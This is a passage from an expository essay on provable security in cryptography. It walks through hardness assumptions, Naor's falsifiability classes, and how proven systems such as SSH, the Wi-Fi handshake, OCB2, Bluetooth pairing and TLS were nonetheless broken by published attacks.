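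Backes and colleagues prove that for every feasible adversary against the real library, some adversary against the ideal one can have the same effect on honest users, apart from differences that no feasible test can detect. A proof that a protocol is secure with the ideal library therefore also holds for the real one, even if the proof doesn't mention probabilities or computing power.

The argument uses a simulator that translates between the real adversary and the ideal library. When one honest user sends another an encrypted message, the simulator must give the adversary a ciphertext, but the ideal library provides only the message's length. The simulator therefore encrypts a fixed dummy message of the same length. An adversary who noticed the difference could distinguish encryptions of two messages of equal length, and so win the two-message game. Because honest users may also decrypt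 whatever the adversary sends them, the encryption must be secure against chosen-ciphertext attack. Further reductions show that the adversary has a negligible probability of forging a signature or guessing a nonce.

Backes and colleagues then used the library to analyze Lowe's repaired version of the Needham–Schroeder protocol. They showed that if $B$ finishes a run with $A$, then $A$ has started one with $B$. This always holds with the ideal library, and it fails only with negligible probability with the real library.

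Warinschi independently proved the repaired protocol secure and showed that encryption secure only against chosen plaintext isn't enough for it. Suppose users encrypt each part of a message separately with ElGamal, so that $B$'s reply consists of three ciphertexts containing $N_A$, $N_B$ and the name $B$. This scheme still passes the two-message game, but $Z$ can replace the third ciphertext with his own name, encrypted with $A$'s public key. $A$ then finds the name it expects and returns $N_B$ to $Z$, so Lowe's original attack works despite the repair.

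The result of Backes and colleagues is asymptotic, so it gives no figure for any particular key length. It also doesn't rule out $B$ finishing several runs when $A$ has started only one, though a small change to the protocol would prevent this. Because of the limits of real ciphers, the ideal library differs from the Dolev–Yao model in several ways. For example, the adversary learns how long messages are, and users cannot send each other secret keys. Backes and colleagues also report that the usual symbolic rules for hash functions and for combining two strings bit by bit (XOR) cannot be justified in general.

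More recent tools avoid listing the adversary's powers. In Squirrel, a proof assistant that Barthe describes, the user states what the adversary cannot do, such as tell two ciphertexts apart, and the adversary may do anything else. Forgetting one of these limits can at worst make a proof fail, whereas a Dolev–Yao checker may prove an insecure protocol secure if its user forgets one of the adversary's powers.

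## What the hardness assumption rests on

The reduction for ElGamal is one step in a longer argument:

1. Anyone who could feasibly break ElGamal could feasibly solve the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem.
2. Nobody can feasibly solve that problem.
3. Therefore nobody can feasibly break ElGamal.

The reduction proves that breaking the cipher would mean solving the underlying problem, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard. The assumption that it is hard rests on nobody having found an efficient way to solve it, just as confidence in a cipher can rest on nobody having found an attack.

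In *Quantum Security of Cryptographic Primitives*, Gagliardoni (2017) says that proofs turned cryptography into a deductive discipline, but accepts that nobody can guarantee the hardness assumptions behind those proofs hold.

### Why cryptographers assume hardness

Diffie and Hellman explained in 1976 why it is so difficult to prove a cipher secure. If a cipher is quick to use, an analyst who has one message and its ciphertext can quickly check any guess at the key by encrypting the message and comparing the results. Computer scientists call a problem NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and P if a solution is also quick to find, where "quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Breaking such a cipher is therefore an NP problem. If every NP problem were in P, every such cipher would be breakable, so proving even one of them secure would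 also prove that P and NP differ. Whether they differ is a major open question in computer science.

Settling whether P equals NP wouldn't be enough, because the theory concerns worst cases and a cipher needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. Diffie and Hellman's example is the knapsack problem: given 100 whole numbers and a total, find some of the numbers that add up to the total. It is one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a quick method for every case of it would give a quick method for every NP problem. But it is easy if the numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because writing the total in binary gives the answer. It is also easier if each number is only 32 bits long. The total then has at most 39 bits, which means that many selections give the same total, and guessing finds one after about $2^{38}$ tries, although there are $2^{100}$ selections.

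### What a shared problem gains

Proving that a cipher is as hard to break as a mathematical problem is to solve gives better evidence that the cipher is secure, even if both have only survived attack so far. "Find the two primes whose product is $N$" takes one line to state, so people who know nothing about ciphers can work on it. Work on factoring also accumulates, whereas a year spent attacking one cipher may reveal little about the next. Anyone who found a fast method would be famous, and companies sometimes offer money as well. Solutions are also easy to check by multiplying the two primes.

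The drawback is that systems resting on the same problem fail together. A designer accepts this risk in exchange for a better-tested assumption.

Much encryption doesn't get this benefit. Block ciphers such as AES, which scramble data in fixed-size blocks under a shared key, are several orders of magnitude faster than any scheme based on factoring. According to Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), they don't seem to yield any assumption simpler than "this scheme is secure". People typically use public-key methods only to agree on a key, then encrypt the message itself with a block cipher. The secrecy of the message therefore depends on attacks on that particular design having failed, as it did in Kerckhoffs's day.

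### Assumptions that a challenge can refute

A reduction is worth little if the assumption merely restates the conclusion. In Naor's example, a cryptographer, Alice, shows her colleague Bob a new signature scheme with very short signatures. She bases its security on the assumption that nobody who has seen many valid signatures can produce a new one. Bob has to ask whether this assumption is weaker than "this signature scheme is secure".

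Naor asks how someone could show that an assumption is false. The designer publishes a randomly chosen challenge that anyone may try to solve. If the assumption is false, whoever can break it should be able to solve the challenge almost every time. Naor grades assumptions by how much work it takes to set the challenge and check the answer.

A hardness assumption usually limits the adversary's chance of success to a tiny $\varepsilon$, such as one in a trillion. The assumption is false if slightly more than one case in a trillion is easy, but a single random challenge would almost never be one of the easy cases.

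Discrete logarithms avoid the difficulty because a solver can turn any case into a random one. To find $x$ from $g^x$, the solver picks a random $s$, computes $g^x \cdot g^s = g^{x+s}$, solves for $x+s$ and subtracts $s$. In the small example with base 4 and modulus 11, the public key was 9. If $s$ is 4, the solver multiplies 9 by $4^4 \equiv 3$ to get 5, which is $4^2$. Subtracting 4 from the exponent 2 gives $-2$, which is 3 modulo 5, the secret. Someone who can solve one case in a million can randomize a case about a million times until a solvable one comes up, so one random challenge is enough to test the assumption. Naor calls such an assumption efficiently falsifiable.

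Factoring also qualifies, though less directly. The designer publishes a function that computes a short digest of a number, along with one digest value, and accepts the factors of any suitable $N$ with that digest. The function and digest value take very little space to publish, but they specify a set of numbers large enough to include one that is easy to factor.

For the RSA cipher, the assumption is that nobody can find $a$ from $a^e \bmod N$ without knowing the factors of $N$. Naor found no equally compact challenge for testing this assumption. The challenge's designer has to publish about $1/\varepsilon$ random cases and accept a solution to any of them, so the assumption is falsifiable but not efficiently falsifiable.

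The claim that a signature scheme is secure is harder to test, because the adversary may ask for signatures on messages it chooses during the attack. The designer therefore cannot publish all the possible answers in advance and has to run the attacker's program to see whether it succeeds. Naor calls such claims somewhat falsifiable, and he puts most encryption schemes in the same class. A reduction is interesting when it replaces such an assumption with an efficiently falsifiable one, as the reduction for ElGamal does.

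Some assumptions don't fit any of the classes. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption is that someone given $g$ and $h = g^x$ can produce a pair of the form $(g^z, h^z)$ only by choosing $z$ first. More precisely, for every program that outputs such pairs, there is another that also outputs $z$. To refute this, a critic would have to show that some program outputs such pairs and has no such counterpart. Writing a program that outputs pairs isn't enough, because somebody might still find a way to extract $z$ from it.

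Naor's test doesn't measure how hard people have tried to break an assumption. He lists this among its limits, since the history of attempts is a major reason for adopting an assumption. A published challenge at least gives people something to attempt. He also wanted testable assumptions about physical devices and human users, which would be closer to an assumed limit on what an AI system can do.

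An assumption can pass the test and still be too closely tied to one scheme. Cryptographers have proposed many complicated assumptions that are hard to separate from the constructions that use them. Few people will study a problem that matters only to one scheme, so a good assumption should also make sense to someone who has never heard of the scheme.

### Attacks that exist and attacks that people know

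The history of failed attempts to find a feasible solver directly supports only the claim that nobody knows one, not the claim that none exists. Diffie and Hellman defined a quasi secure cipher as one that has a fast method of attack that nobody, including the designer, can feasibly find. They compared a cipher with a hidden weakness to a combination lock. The person who set the combination can open the lock in seconds, but if he forgets it, he has no advantage over anyone else. They saw essentially no practical difference between a secure cipher and a quasi secure one.

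For hash functions, a fast attack certainly exists. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short digest, and it is collision resistant if nobody can find two messages with the same digest. SHA-1 has 160-bit digests, so there are $2^{160}$ of them, but there are $2^{161} - 1$ strings of at most 160 bits. Two of these strings must therefore have the same digest, and a program that prints those two is short and fast. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that "no efficient algorithm finds a collision" is therefore false for every such function. People mean that no human being knows such an algorithm, as *A footnote on collision-resistance*, a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, also explains.

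Theorists had usually avoided this problem by studying large families of hash functions and choosing one member at random after the adversary is fixed, so nobody can build the right collision into the adversary's program in advance. But NIST, the US standards agency that published SHA-1, never claimed to have picked it at random from a family.

Rogaway's solution is to state the theorem as an explicit recipe for turning an attack on the protocol into a collision. The usual form, "if an efficient attack on the protocol exists, an efficient method of finding collisions exists", is trivially true because the method always exists. Suppose Alice signs long messages by signing their digests, and an attacker who has seen some of her signatures forges one on a new message. If the new message has the same digest as one she signed, the two messages are a collision. Otherwise, the attacker has forged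 a signature on a new digest, which breaks the underlying signature scheme. Anyone who holds the forgery can tell which has happened by comparing digests.

The recipe works even if the attack comes from a sealed device or a human brain whose workings nobody understands. The ElGamal proof has this form because its solver uses the adversary as a component without looking inside.

A theorem of this form gives a way to turn one known attack into another, so its conclusion depends on what people know, which can change.

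### The break of SIKE

SIKE was a public-key system for agreeing on a key, meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. It was based on SIDH, a key exchange that Jao and De Feo proposed in 2011. SIDH uses elliptic curves, which are sets of solutions to equations such as $y^2 = x^3 + x$, here in a finite number system, with a rule for adding two solutions to get a third. An isogeny is a map from one curve to another that respects this addition. Each party starts from the same public curve, applies a secret isogeny and publishes the resulting curve.

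Finding an isogeny between two given curves seems to be hard. But the parties in SIDH needed more information to arrive at a common key, so each also published where its secret isogeny sent two agreed points. SIDH therefore relied on the narrower assumption that the isogeny remains hard to find even for someone who knows where it sent those points.

On 30 July 2022, Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, showed how to recover the secret key by using those points. NIST had advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for quantum-resistant standards 25 days earlier. Castryck and Decru (2023) later listed the best general attack known before theirs, which took about $p^{1/4}$ steps on an ordinary computer, where $p$ is the prime that defines the number system. The number in the name of each version of SIKE is the length of $p$ in bits, so this attack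 can be compared with the new running times on a single processor core:

| Version | NIST security level | Steps for the best earlier general attack | Time for the 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | about $2^{108}$ | 62 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | about $2^{126}$ | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | about $2^{152}$ | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | about $2^{188}$ | 20 hours 37 minutes |

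A revised version of the attack broke SIKEp434 in about ten minutes.

The method exploits the weakness that Shannon found in elementary ciphers, where an analyst can guess a small part of the key and check it separately. The attacker guesses the next digit or two of the key, written in base 3, then joins two curves into one larger object and follows a chain of maps that depends on the published points. If the guess is right, the final object splits into two curves again, which almost never happens if the guess is wrong. SIKEp434 has about $2^{217}$ possible keys, but the basic form of the attack needs only about 300 of these tests.

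The result soon became hard to dispute. Two days later, Sutherland (2022) presented it in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* and set out to solve, in under five minutes, a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. By 8 August, Pope (2022) had described a version in free mathematical software in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*. Microsoft now warns on its project page, *Post-Quantum Cryptography Team SIDH / SIKE*, that SIDH and SIKE are insecure and should not be used.

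The assumption behind SIDH was about eleven years old when it was broken. The cryptographer Peikert, quoted in a news article that StatNano (2022) reposted, said that serious attacks usually come soon after a proposal, build up over time, or only weaken a system. Attacks on SIDH instead went from "essentially no progress" to a total break.

An earlier attack had already used the extra points against versions of SIDH with lopsided parameters. This gave some reason for caution, but nobody had a reliable way to turn such warnings into a probability that SIDH would be broken. In hindsight, the age of the general isogeny problem was poor evidence that the narrower one was hard.

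Castryck and Decru's attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before SIDH. The fast attack was possible from the day SIDH was proposed, and an essential part of it was already in print, so SIDH was in effect quasi secure until 2022. Just before posting their paper, Castryck and Decru learned that two other mathematicians, Maino and Martindale, were pursuing related ideas, so someone else would probably have found the attack soon.

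### Factoring with a quantum computer

A hardness assumption can also fail because the adversary's equipment changes. Gagliardoni notes that the usual assumptions include a belief that future computers will be faster but not different in kind. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could efficiently factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms, so a large enough one would break both RSA and ElGamal.

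The estimated size of a quantum computer that could factor RSA numbers also depends on the best method known. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could factor a 2048-bit RSA number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to less than a million qubits, running for less than a week. Both estimates assume the same hardware error rate and speed, so the reduction in qubits came entirely from better methods. Like any known attack, these methods give only an upper bound on the resources required.

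Replacing the old problems with ones that seem hard for quantum computers doesn't guarantee that the proofs still hold. Some reductions run the adversary, reset it to an earlier point and run it again to compare the two outcomes. Gagliardoni explains that this often fails with a quantum adversary, because quantum mechanics doesn't always allow a partial reset. He found that people had updated old schemes by substituting a quantum-resistant assumption, ignoring the possibility that the proof no longer held. The reduction for ElGamal runs the adversary only once, so it doesn't have this problem, but its assumption fails against a quantum computer.

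### What a revision does to earlier claims

The 2022 attack didn't contradict any proof about SIKE. A theorem of the form "if this problem is hard, the system is secure" remains true when the problem turns out to be easy, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to trust the system.

A smaller improvement in the best known method changes the numbers in a claim. Diffie and Hellman's estimate of $10^{30}$ operations for a modulus of 200 binary digits is long out of date, because better methods can now easily solve the problem at that size. People now use moduli of 2,048 binary digits or more. With a concrete reduction, they can put the new number of operations needed to solve the problem into the old formula and calculate what guarantee remains.

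New keys protect only new messages, so an eavesdropper who recorded a conversation protected by SIKE in 2021 can decrypt it now. To promise that a message will stay secret for thirty years, a designer has to assume that nobody will find a feasible attack in that time. A later attack does less damage to signatures, because a check made before any attack was known is still good evidence. But anyone who checks the same signature afterwards has to consider that it may be a forgery.

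Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, observes that a party that breaks one assumption or system can reduce trust in any other, so the usual reading of security proofs may give unwarranted confidence. He still considers the method sound if designers choose their assumptions carefully, and he sees a stronger case for combiners, which join several schemes so that the result is secure as long as one of them is. For example, two people could agree on one key with SIKE and another with an ordinary Diffie–Hellman exchange, and derive the key they use from both. If they had done this before SIKE was broken in July 2022, an eavesdropper would still have to break the Diffie–Hellman exchange to read their messages.

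## Proven systems that were broken

SIKE failed because its hardness assumption was false. A proven system can also fail when its hardness assumption holds. The proof may cover a simpler system than the one people run, assume a weaker adversary than the one they face, or contain a mistake.

### SSH and the encrypted length

SSH is a protocol for logging in to a remote computer. It sends data in packets, each beginning with a 32-bit number that gives the packet's length. SSH encrypts this number along with the rest of the packet to hide where packets begin and end. The sender also attaches an authentication tag, a short code computed from the packet and a secret key, so that the receiver can detect changes.

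SSH most commonly used a block cipher in CBC mode, which chains the blocks of a message together. Write $F$ for the block cipher under the current key, and $\oplus$ for combining two strings bit by bit, so that the result is 1 wherever they differ. The sender combines each plaintext block $p_i$ with the previous ciphertext block and encrypts the result:

$$c_i = F(c_{i-1} \oplus p_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_i = c_{i-1} \oplus F^{-1}(c_i).$$

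Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, found this design insecure. SSH combined the first block of each packet with the previous packet's last ciphertext block, which an eavesdropper had already seen. An adversary who could choose messages could use this to tell which of two messages SSH had encrypted. They proposed several small changes and proved that the modified versions resist chosen-ciphertext attacks. One version kept CBC but started each packet from a fresh random block and used random padding. Another used counter mode, in which the sender encrypts successive values of a counter and uses the results as a pad. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, specified counter mode for SSH in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Encryption Modes* (2006). The standard cites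 the 2002 work as showing how to modify SSH so that it "provably preserves privacy and integrity".

In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, showed how to recover plaintext from OpenSSH. This program and its derivatives then made up more than 80% of SSH implementations on the internet. The attack uses the length field:

1. The attacker copies a ciphertext block $c^*$ from the connection, together with the block $c'$ that came before it. He wants the plaintext $p^*$ of $c^*$.
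2. When the connection goes quiet, he sends $c^*$ to the server as the start of a new packet.
3. The last block that the server received was $c_n$, so it decrypts $c^*$ to $P = c_n \oplus F^{-1}(c^*)$. It reads the first 32 bits of $P$ as a length and waits for that much data.
4. The attacker sends random blocks one at a time. Once the server has enough data, it checks the tag, finds it wrong and closes the connection with an error message. The amount of data it accepted reveals the length, and so the first 32 bits of $P$.
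5. Since $p^* = c' \oplus c_n \oplus P$, the attacker can now calculate the first 32 bits of $p^*$.

This would work every time against a server that accepted any length, after about $2^{27}$ blocks on average. OpenSSH rejected lengths above $2^{18}$ bytes, so the first 14 bits of $P$ had to be zero, which happens by chance once in $2^{14}$ (16,384) attempts. The length also had to fit a whole number of 16-byte blocks, which happens one time in 16. The attack therefore recovered 32 bits with probability $2^{-18}$, about one in 262,000, and each failure closed the connection. OpenSSH reported the two kinds of bad length differently, so passing the first check alone revealed 14 bits.

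These chances are small, but some programs reconnect automatically and send the same password each time. An attacker who chooses when to inject the stolen block could then get 32 bits of the password within $2^{14} + 2^4$, or 16,400, connections. Albrecht and colleagues found that the 32-bit attack worked reliably on a server they had altered to pass the length check more often. On the unaltered server, they recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 bits in the time they had.

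OpenSSH used the original design, which Bellare and colleagues had already called insecure, so the attack on it did not disprove any theorem. But the attack also works on the version they proved secure, which uses random starting blocks, if OpenSSH adopts that version in the obvious way. The attack is even easier there because the attacker can choose the starting block.

In the 2002 model, the adversary submits a complete ciphertext and gets back either a message or a single error symbol, and packets have no length field. This interface doesn't match that of a real server, which accepts ciphertext in pieces, uses decrypted data to decide how much more to read, and reveals something about why decryption failed.

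The 2009 attack does not work against SSH in counter mode. If an attacker moves a stolen block to a new place in the stream, the server applies the pad for the new place, and the result gives no information about the original plaintext. The 2002 proof could not have established this, because its model left out the length field. Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, proved SSH in counter mode secure in a larger model based on the specification and on OpenSSH's actual behaviour. OpenSSH had by then started to prefer counter mode, but old versions stayed in use. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, scanned the internet in late 2015 and early 2016, and their first scan found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the 2009 attack.

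### Wi-Fi and the key that a device installs twice

When a phone joins a password-protected Wi-Fi network, it runs a four-message handshake with the access point, the device that connects it to the network. The access point sends a nonce, and the phone replies with a nonce of its own. Both then compute a session key from the two nonces and a secret they already share. In the third message, the access point confirms it has the key. The phone acknowledges this in the fourth message and installs the key, meaning it starts encrypting data with the key.

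In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that the Wi-Fi session key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the encryption of Wi-Fi traffic without contradicting either result.

Radio messages often get lost, so an access point that doesn't receive the fourth message sends the third one again. In Vanhoef and Piessens's attack, someone positioned between the phone and the access point blocks the fourth message. The phone has already installed the key and begins sending data packets numbered from 1. When the repeated third message arrives, the phone installs the same key again and restarts the numbering at 1.

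Wi-Fi encryption makes a pad for each packet from the key and the packet's number, so the phone now uses the same pads a second time. In the earlier one-time-pad example, the key KYH turned NOW into XMD. If the sender uses KYH again for THE, the ciphertext is DFL. An attacker who knows that the first message was NOW can subtract it from XMD to get KYH, then decrypt DFL. Internet traffic contains a lot of predictable text, so attackers often know one of the messages. With some of the ciphers that Wi-Fi allows, the attacker can also forge packets.

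The attacker never learns the session key, so the theorem of He and colleagues still holds. Their model ended once the two parties shared a secret key, and it didn't include installing that key. Proofs about the encryption assume that the sender never repeats a packet number under one key, but nobody had proved that the handshake guarantees this. The fix is to make devices install any given key only once. In 2020, Cas Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin to prove the repaired protocol secure in a much more detailed model that includes key installation.

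### Timing a secret calculation

In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that the time a computer takes to calculate with a secret can reveal the secret. In ElGamal decryption, for example, the receiver computes $c_1^x$, where $c_1$ comes from the ciphertext and $x$ is the private key. A common method goes through the bits of $x$ from left to right. At each bit it squares the running result, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies by $c_1$. For $x = 13$, which is 1101 in binary, the running result goes from $c_1$ to $c_1^3$, $c_1^6$ and $c_1^{13}$.

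The time for one multiplication varies slightly with the numbers involved. Suppose an attacker has timed the decryption of many ciphertexts, already knows the first few bits of $x$, and wants the next one. For each ciphertext, he can calculate the running result and, from that, how long the extra multiplication would take if the next bit were 1. He subtracts this predicted time from each measured total and measures how much the differences vary.

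If the bit is 1, the receiver did perform that multiplication, so subtracting its time removes some variation. If the bit is 0, the receiver never performed it, and subtracting an unrelated number adds variation. Suppose the total time consists of $k$ independent steps, each with variance $v$. The variance of the remainders is then

$$(k-1)\,v \ \text{ if the bit is 1,} \qquad (k+1)\,v \ \text{ if it is 0.}$$

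With enough timings, the attacker can tell these apart and move on to the next bit. Recovering a 256-bit key takes about 256 such decisions, whereas trying every key would take up to $2^{256}$ guesses.

The chosen-ciphertext game doesn't model how long the referee takes to reply, so a proof about the game doesn't cover an attacker who measures response times. Other systems can have the same gap, because any program may take longer with some secrets than with others.

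Kocher suggested disguising the numbers, which is now called blinding. In ElGamal the receiver can pick a fresh random $u$ and compute

$$(c_1\, g^u)^x = c_1^x\, h^u,$$

then divide by $h^u$. The attacker doesn't know $u$, so he can't predict how long any step should take. Programmers can also write code that takes the same time whatever the secret is, but this needs care. Koblitz and Menezes describe the common advice to insert a dummy multiplication whenever the bit is 0. An attacker who can disturb the device during a particular step will then see whether the final answer comes out wrong. If it doesn't, the step was a dummy and the bit was 0.

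### OCB2 and a false theorem

OCB2 is a method for encrypting and authenticating messages with a block cipher in a single pass. It appeared in 2004 with a proof of security and became part of an international standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed how to forge a message after seeing one suitable encryption.

Let $E$ be the block cipher under the secret key, and let $L = E(N)$, where $N$ is a nonce that the sender never repeats. OCB2 hides its inputs with multiples of $L$, in a number system where adding means $\oplus$. Thus $3L = 2L \oplus L$ and $6L = 4L \oplus 2L$. Write $\lambda$ for the fixed block that encodes "the last block is full". A message of two full blocks, $M_1$ and $M_2$, with no accompanying header, becomes

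$$C_1 = E(M_1 \oplus 2L) \oplus 2L, \qquad C_2 = M_2 \oplus E(\lambda \oplus 4L),$$

with a tag that depends on both blocks. A message of a single full block $M$ becomes

$$C = M \oplus E(\lambda \oplus 2L), \qquad T = E(M \oplus 6L).$$

The attacker needs the encryption of a two-block message in which $M_1$ is $\lambda$ and he knows $M_2$. He then sends the receiver a one-block ciphertext with the same nonce:

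$$C' = C_1 \oplus \lambda, \qquad T' = C_2 \oplus M_2.$$

Because $M_1 = \lambda$, the value $E(\lambda \oplus 2L)$ equals $C_1 \oplus 2L$. The receiver therefore decrypts $C'$ to

$$M' = C_1 \oplus \lambda \oplus C_1 \oplus 2L = \lambda \oplus 2L.$$

It then computes the tag it expects:

$$E(M' \oplus 6L) = E(\lambda \oplus 2L \oplus 6L) = E(\lambda \oplus 4L) = C_2 \oplus M_2.$$

This equals $T'$, so the receiver accepts a message that nobody sent. The calculation works for any block cipher, however strong, so it refutes the theorem itself rather than one of its assumptions.

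The mistake was in how the proof used a component called XEX*. This component is secure only if each multiple of $L$ always masks both the input and the output of the block cipher, or always masks the input alone. In the attack, the sender masks both the input and the output with $2L$ when encrypting the first of two blocks, but the receiver masks only the input with $2L$ when decrypting the single forged block.

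The two discoverers had been re-examining the proofs for educational purposes. They first tried to fix the small flaw they found, because they believed the design was sound. After they published, others soon found stronger attacks. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combined the results, which by then included forging arbitrary messages and recovering complete plaintexts. It also proposed repairs and reported that the standards body was removing OCB2. The attacks don't work on the related designs OCB1 and OCB3. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein noted in November 2018 that OCB3 seemed safe and that its designer had recommended it for years, but he called the OCB2 story "terrifying".

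| Case | What people had proved | Part that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | Modified versions resist an adversary who submits whole ciphertexts and sees one kind of error | The interface: real servers read data in pieces and reveal why decryption failed | Counter mode, later proved secure in a larger model |
| Wi-Fi handshake | The session key stays secret and each side knows the other | The protocol description, which left out key installation | Install each key only once |
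| Timing | Various ciphers resist adversaries who see only inputs and outputs | The interface, which left out time | Blinding, or code whose running time doesn't depend on the secret |
| OCB2 | Messages stay private and nobody can forge them | The proof | Modify OCB2 or use OCB3 |

### What the proofs were worth

Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to the security of real systems and often produces misleading papers. They object in particular to the word "proof", because most people take a proven theorem to be certain and expect its proof to be too technical for anyone but specialists to read. A company that hears its protocol is proven secure may therefore stop looking for attacks. Koblitz and Menezes would prefer "argument", because people expect to be able to follow and question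 an argument.

Their other main complaint is that definitions of security often omit what real attackers can do, and that proofs often concern a simplified version of the real protocol. Bluetooth is an example of the second problem. Two devices agree on a key by a Diffie–Hellman exchange on an elliptic curve, where each public value is a point with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. Each device then displays a six-digit number computed partly from the exchanged points, and the owner checks that the numbers match. A 2009 proof assumed that the number depends on both coordinates of each point, but the real protocol uses only the $x$ coordinates.

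In 2018 Biham and Neumann used this difference. An attacker in the middle replaces both $y$ coordinates with 0, which leaves the displayed numbers unchanged. Multiplying either altered point by any even number gives a result that many devices represent as zero. If both devices picked even secrets, which happens a quarter of the time, they agree on the key 0, which the attacker knows.

A proof can even lead a designer to weaken a protocol. Koblitz and Menezes describe how the designer of HMQV, a key-agreement protocol, left out a check on public keys because his proof seemed not to need it. Earlier designers had added the check to stop a known attack. The proof was flawed, and some versions of HMQV were open to that attack. A seemingly unnecessary check may therefore be a low-effort way to protect against attacks outside the model, although Herley's complaint about needless security rules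 would apply if users had to do the checking.

Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, answered Koblitz and Menezes in 2006. They say he accused them of a "post-modern" denial of scientific progress, a charge they reject. They also report that he, like Katz and Lindell, believes rigorous proofs have turned cryptography from an art into a science. Koblitz and Menezes still accept that proofs force designers to be precise and sometimes expose weak points in a design. Albrecht and colleagues also saw great value in cryptography supported by proofs, even though they had just broken a version of SSH that had been proven secure.

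A more modest defence of proofs is that a precise claim remains useful after it fails, because researchers can use it to find what went wrong. SSH is a fairly good example. Albrecht and colleagues could identify where the model differed from the software, in its single error symbol and missing length field, and Paterson and Watson had a better model within about a year. An informal assurance that SSH was secure would have given researchers nothing so definite to correct.

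But nobody used the 2002 model to find the attack. Anyone could read that its definition had only one error symbol, yet seven years passed before someone published what this left out. The Wi-Fi case is even less favourable, because a list of proven properties doesn't show which property is missing. A reader would have noticed that key installation was absent only if they already suspected that it mattered.

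Stated assumptions are easier to attack than missing ones. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, cites work by Bognar and colleagues on two designs for isolating sensitive code on small processors that had been proven secure. They identified nine assumptions and found a way to exploit every one. In this case the proofs served as a list of targets, as defenders of proofs say they should.

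OCB2 gives evidence both for and against relying on written proofs. Two researchers found its flaw because they had a proof to check line by line, and their search led them directly to the attack. But the error went unnoticed for fourteen years, and the proof probably helped the scheme get into an international standard. Koblitz and Menezes consider flawed proofs a common problem and list ten important ones, seven of them published at the field's two most prestigious conferences. They blame the pressure to publish quickly and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers aren't expected to read. A proof assistant should catch a mistake like the one in OCB2, but it would have accepted the 2002 proof about SSH if the reasoning was correct, because the error there was in what the proof described.

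Critics of the standard definitions are right about timing, which those definitions left out for years while attackers were exploiting it. However, a reader who takes a security claim literally can see that it doesn't cover timing. The cases suggest that people get into trouble mainly when they shorten the claim to "proven secure" and repeat it to someone who won't read the definition.

### Revising models after attacks

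The usual response to an attack is to add it to the model and prove a repaired system secure. This can go wrong, as it did with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that TLS's way of combining authentication with CBC encryption was secure, and he told readers that current implementations were safe. According to Koblitz and Menezes, Krawczyk's model left out padding, the extra bytes that fill the last block.

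Two years later Canvel and colleagues published a padding attack. The attacker alters a ciphertext and sends it to the server, which rejects it because either the padding or the tag is wrong. A server that finds bad padding may stop before checking the tag, so the attacker can tell from the response time which check failed and use this to work out part of the plaintext. In 2006 TLS 1.1 required servers to check the tag even when the padding was bad. A small timing difference remained, but people thought it too small to matter.

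In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved this scheme secure in a new model that included padding. They warned that the result might not apply if the server revealed why it had rejected a message. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson published an attack that measured the remaining timing difference. TLS 1.3, released in 2018, dropped CBC.

The 2011 claim did include the condition that failed, but stating a condition doesn't change how fast a server runs. Whoever deploys the system has to make the condition true.

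Some theorists have tried to cover all such leaks by assuming that the attacker learns no more than a fixed amount about the key, such as half its bits. Koblitz and Menezes think this is hopeless. The amount that leaks depends on the device, its surroundings and how close the attacker can get, so nobody can promise it will stay under the limit. Systems designed to survive such leaks also tend to be slower and more complicated, which gives attackers more to exploit.

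Researchers analysed drafts of TLS 1.3 while its designers could still change it. In 2016 Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin to find that a proposed addition to the draft would have let an attacker impersonate a client, and the designers dealt with the problem before release. Bhargavan and colleagues produced a computer-checked proof of the core protocol.

The earlier analyses of TLS 1.3 still missed an attack on one option, in which two devices identify each other with a key they shared in advance. In March 2019 Drucker and Gueron showed that an attacker can send a device's opening message back to it. If the device also accepts connections with that key, it answers its own message and treats the reply as coming from the other party. The analyses hadn't covered a device that plays both parts. Early analysis did remove at least one serious flaw before anyone depended on the protocol, and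 it's hard to think of another method that would have done so with so little effort.

Böhme argues that nobody should expect this process to finish. His main example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. In 2013 its developers proved that it keeps information in one part of the system from leaking to another. Spectre appeared four years later. It attacks processors that save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. These guesses affect how long later steps take, so an attacker can learn secrets by measuring the timing. To restore the guarantee in full, the seL4 team would have to describe every processor shortcut of this kind, including ones that manufacturers haven't invented yet.

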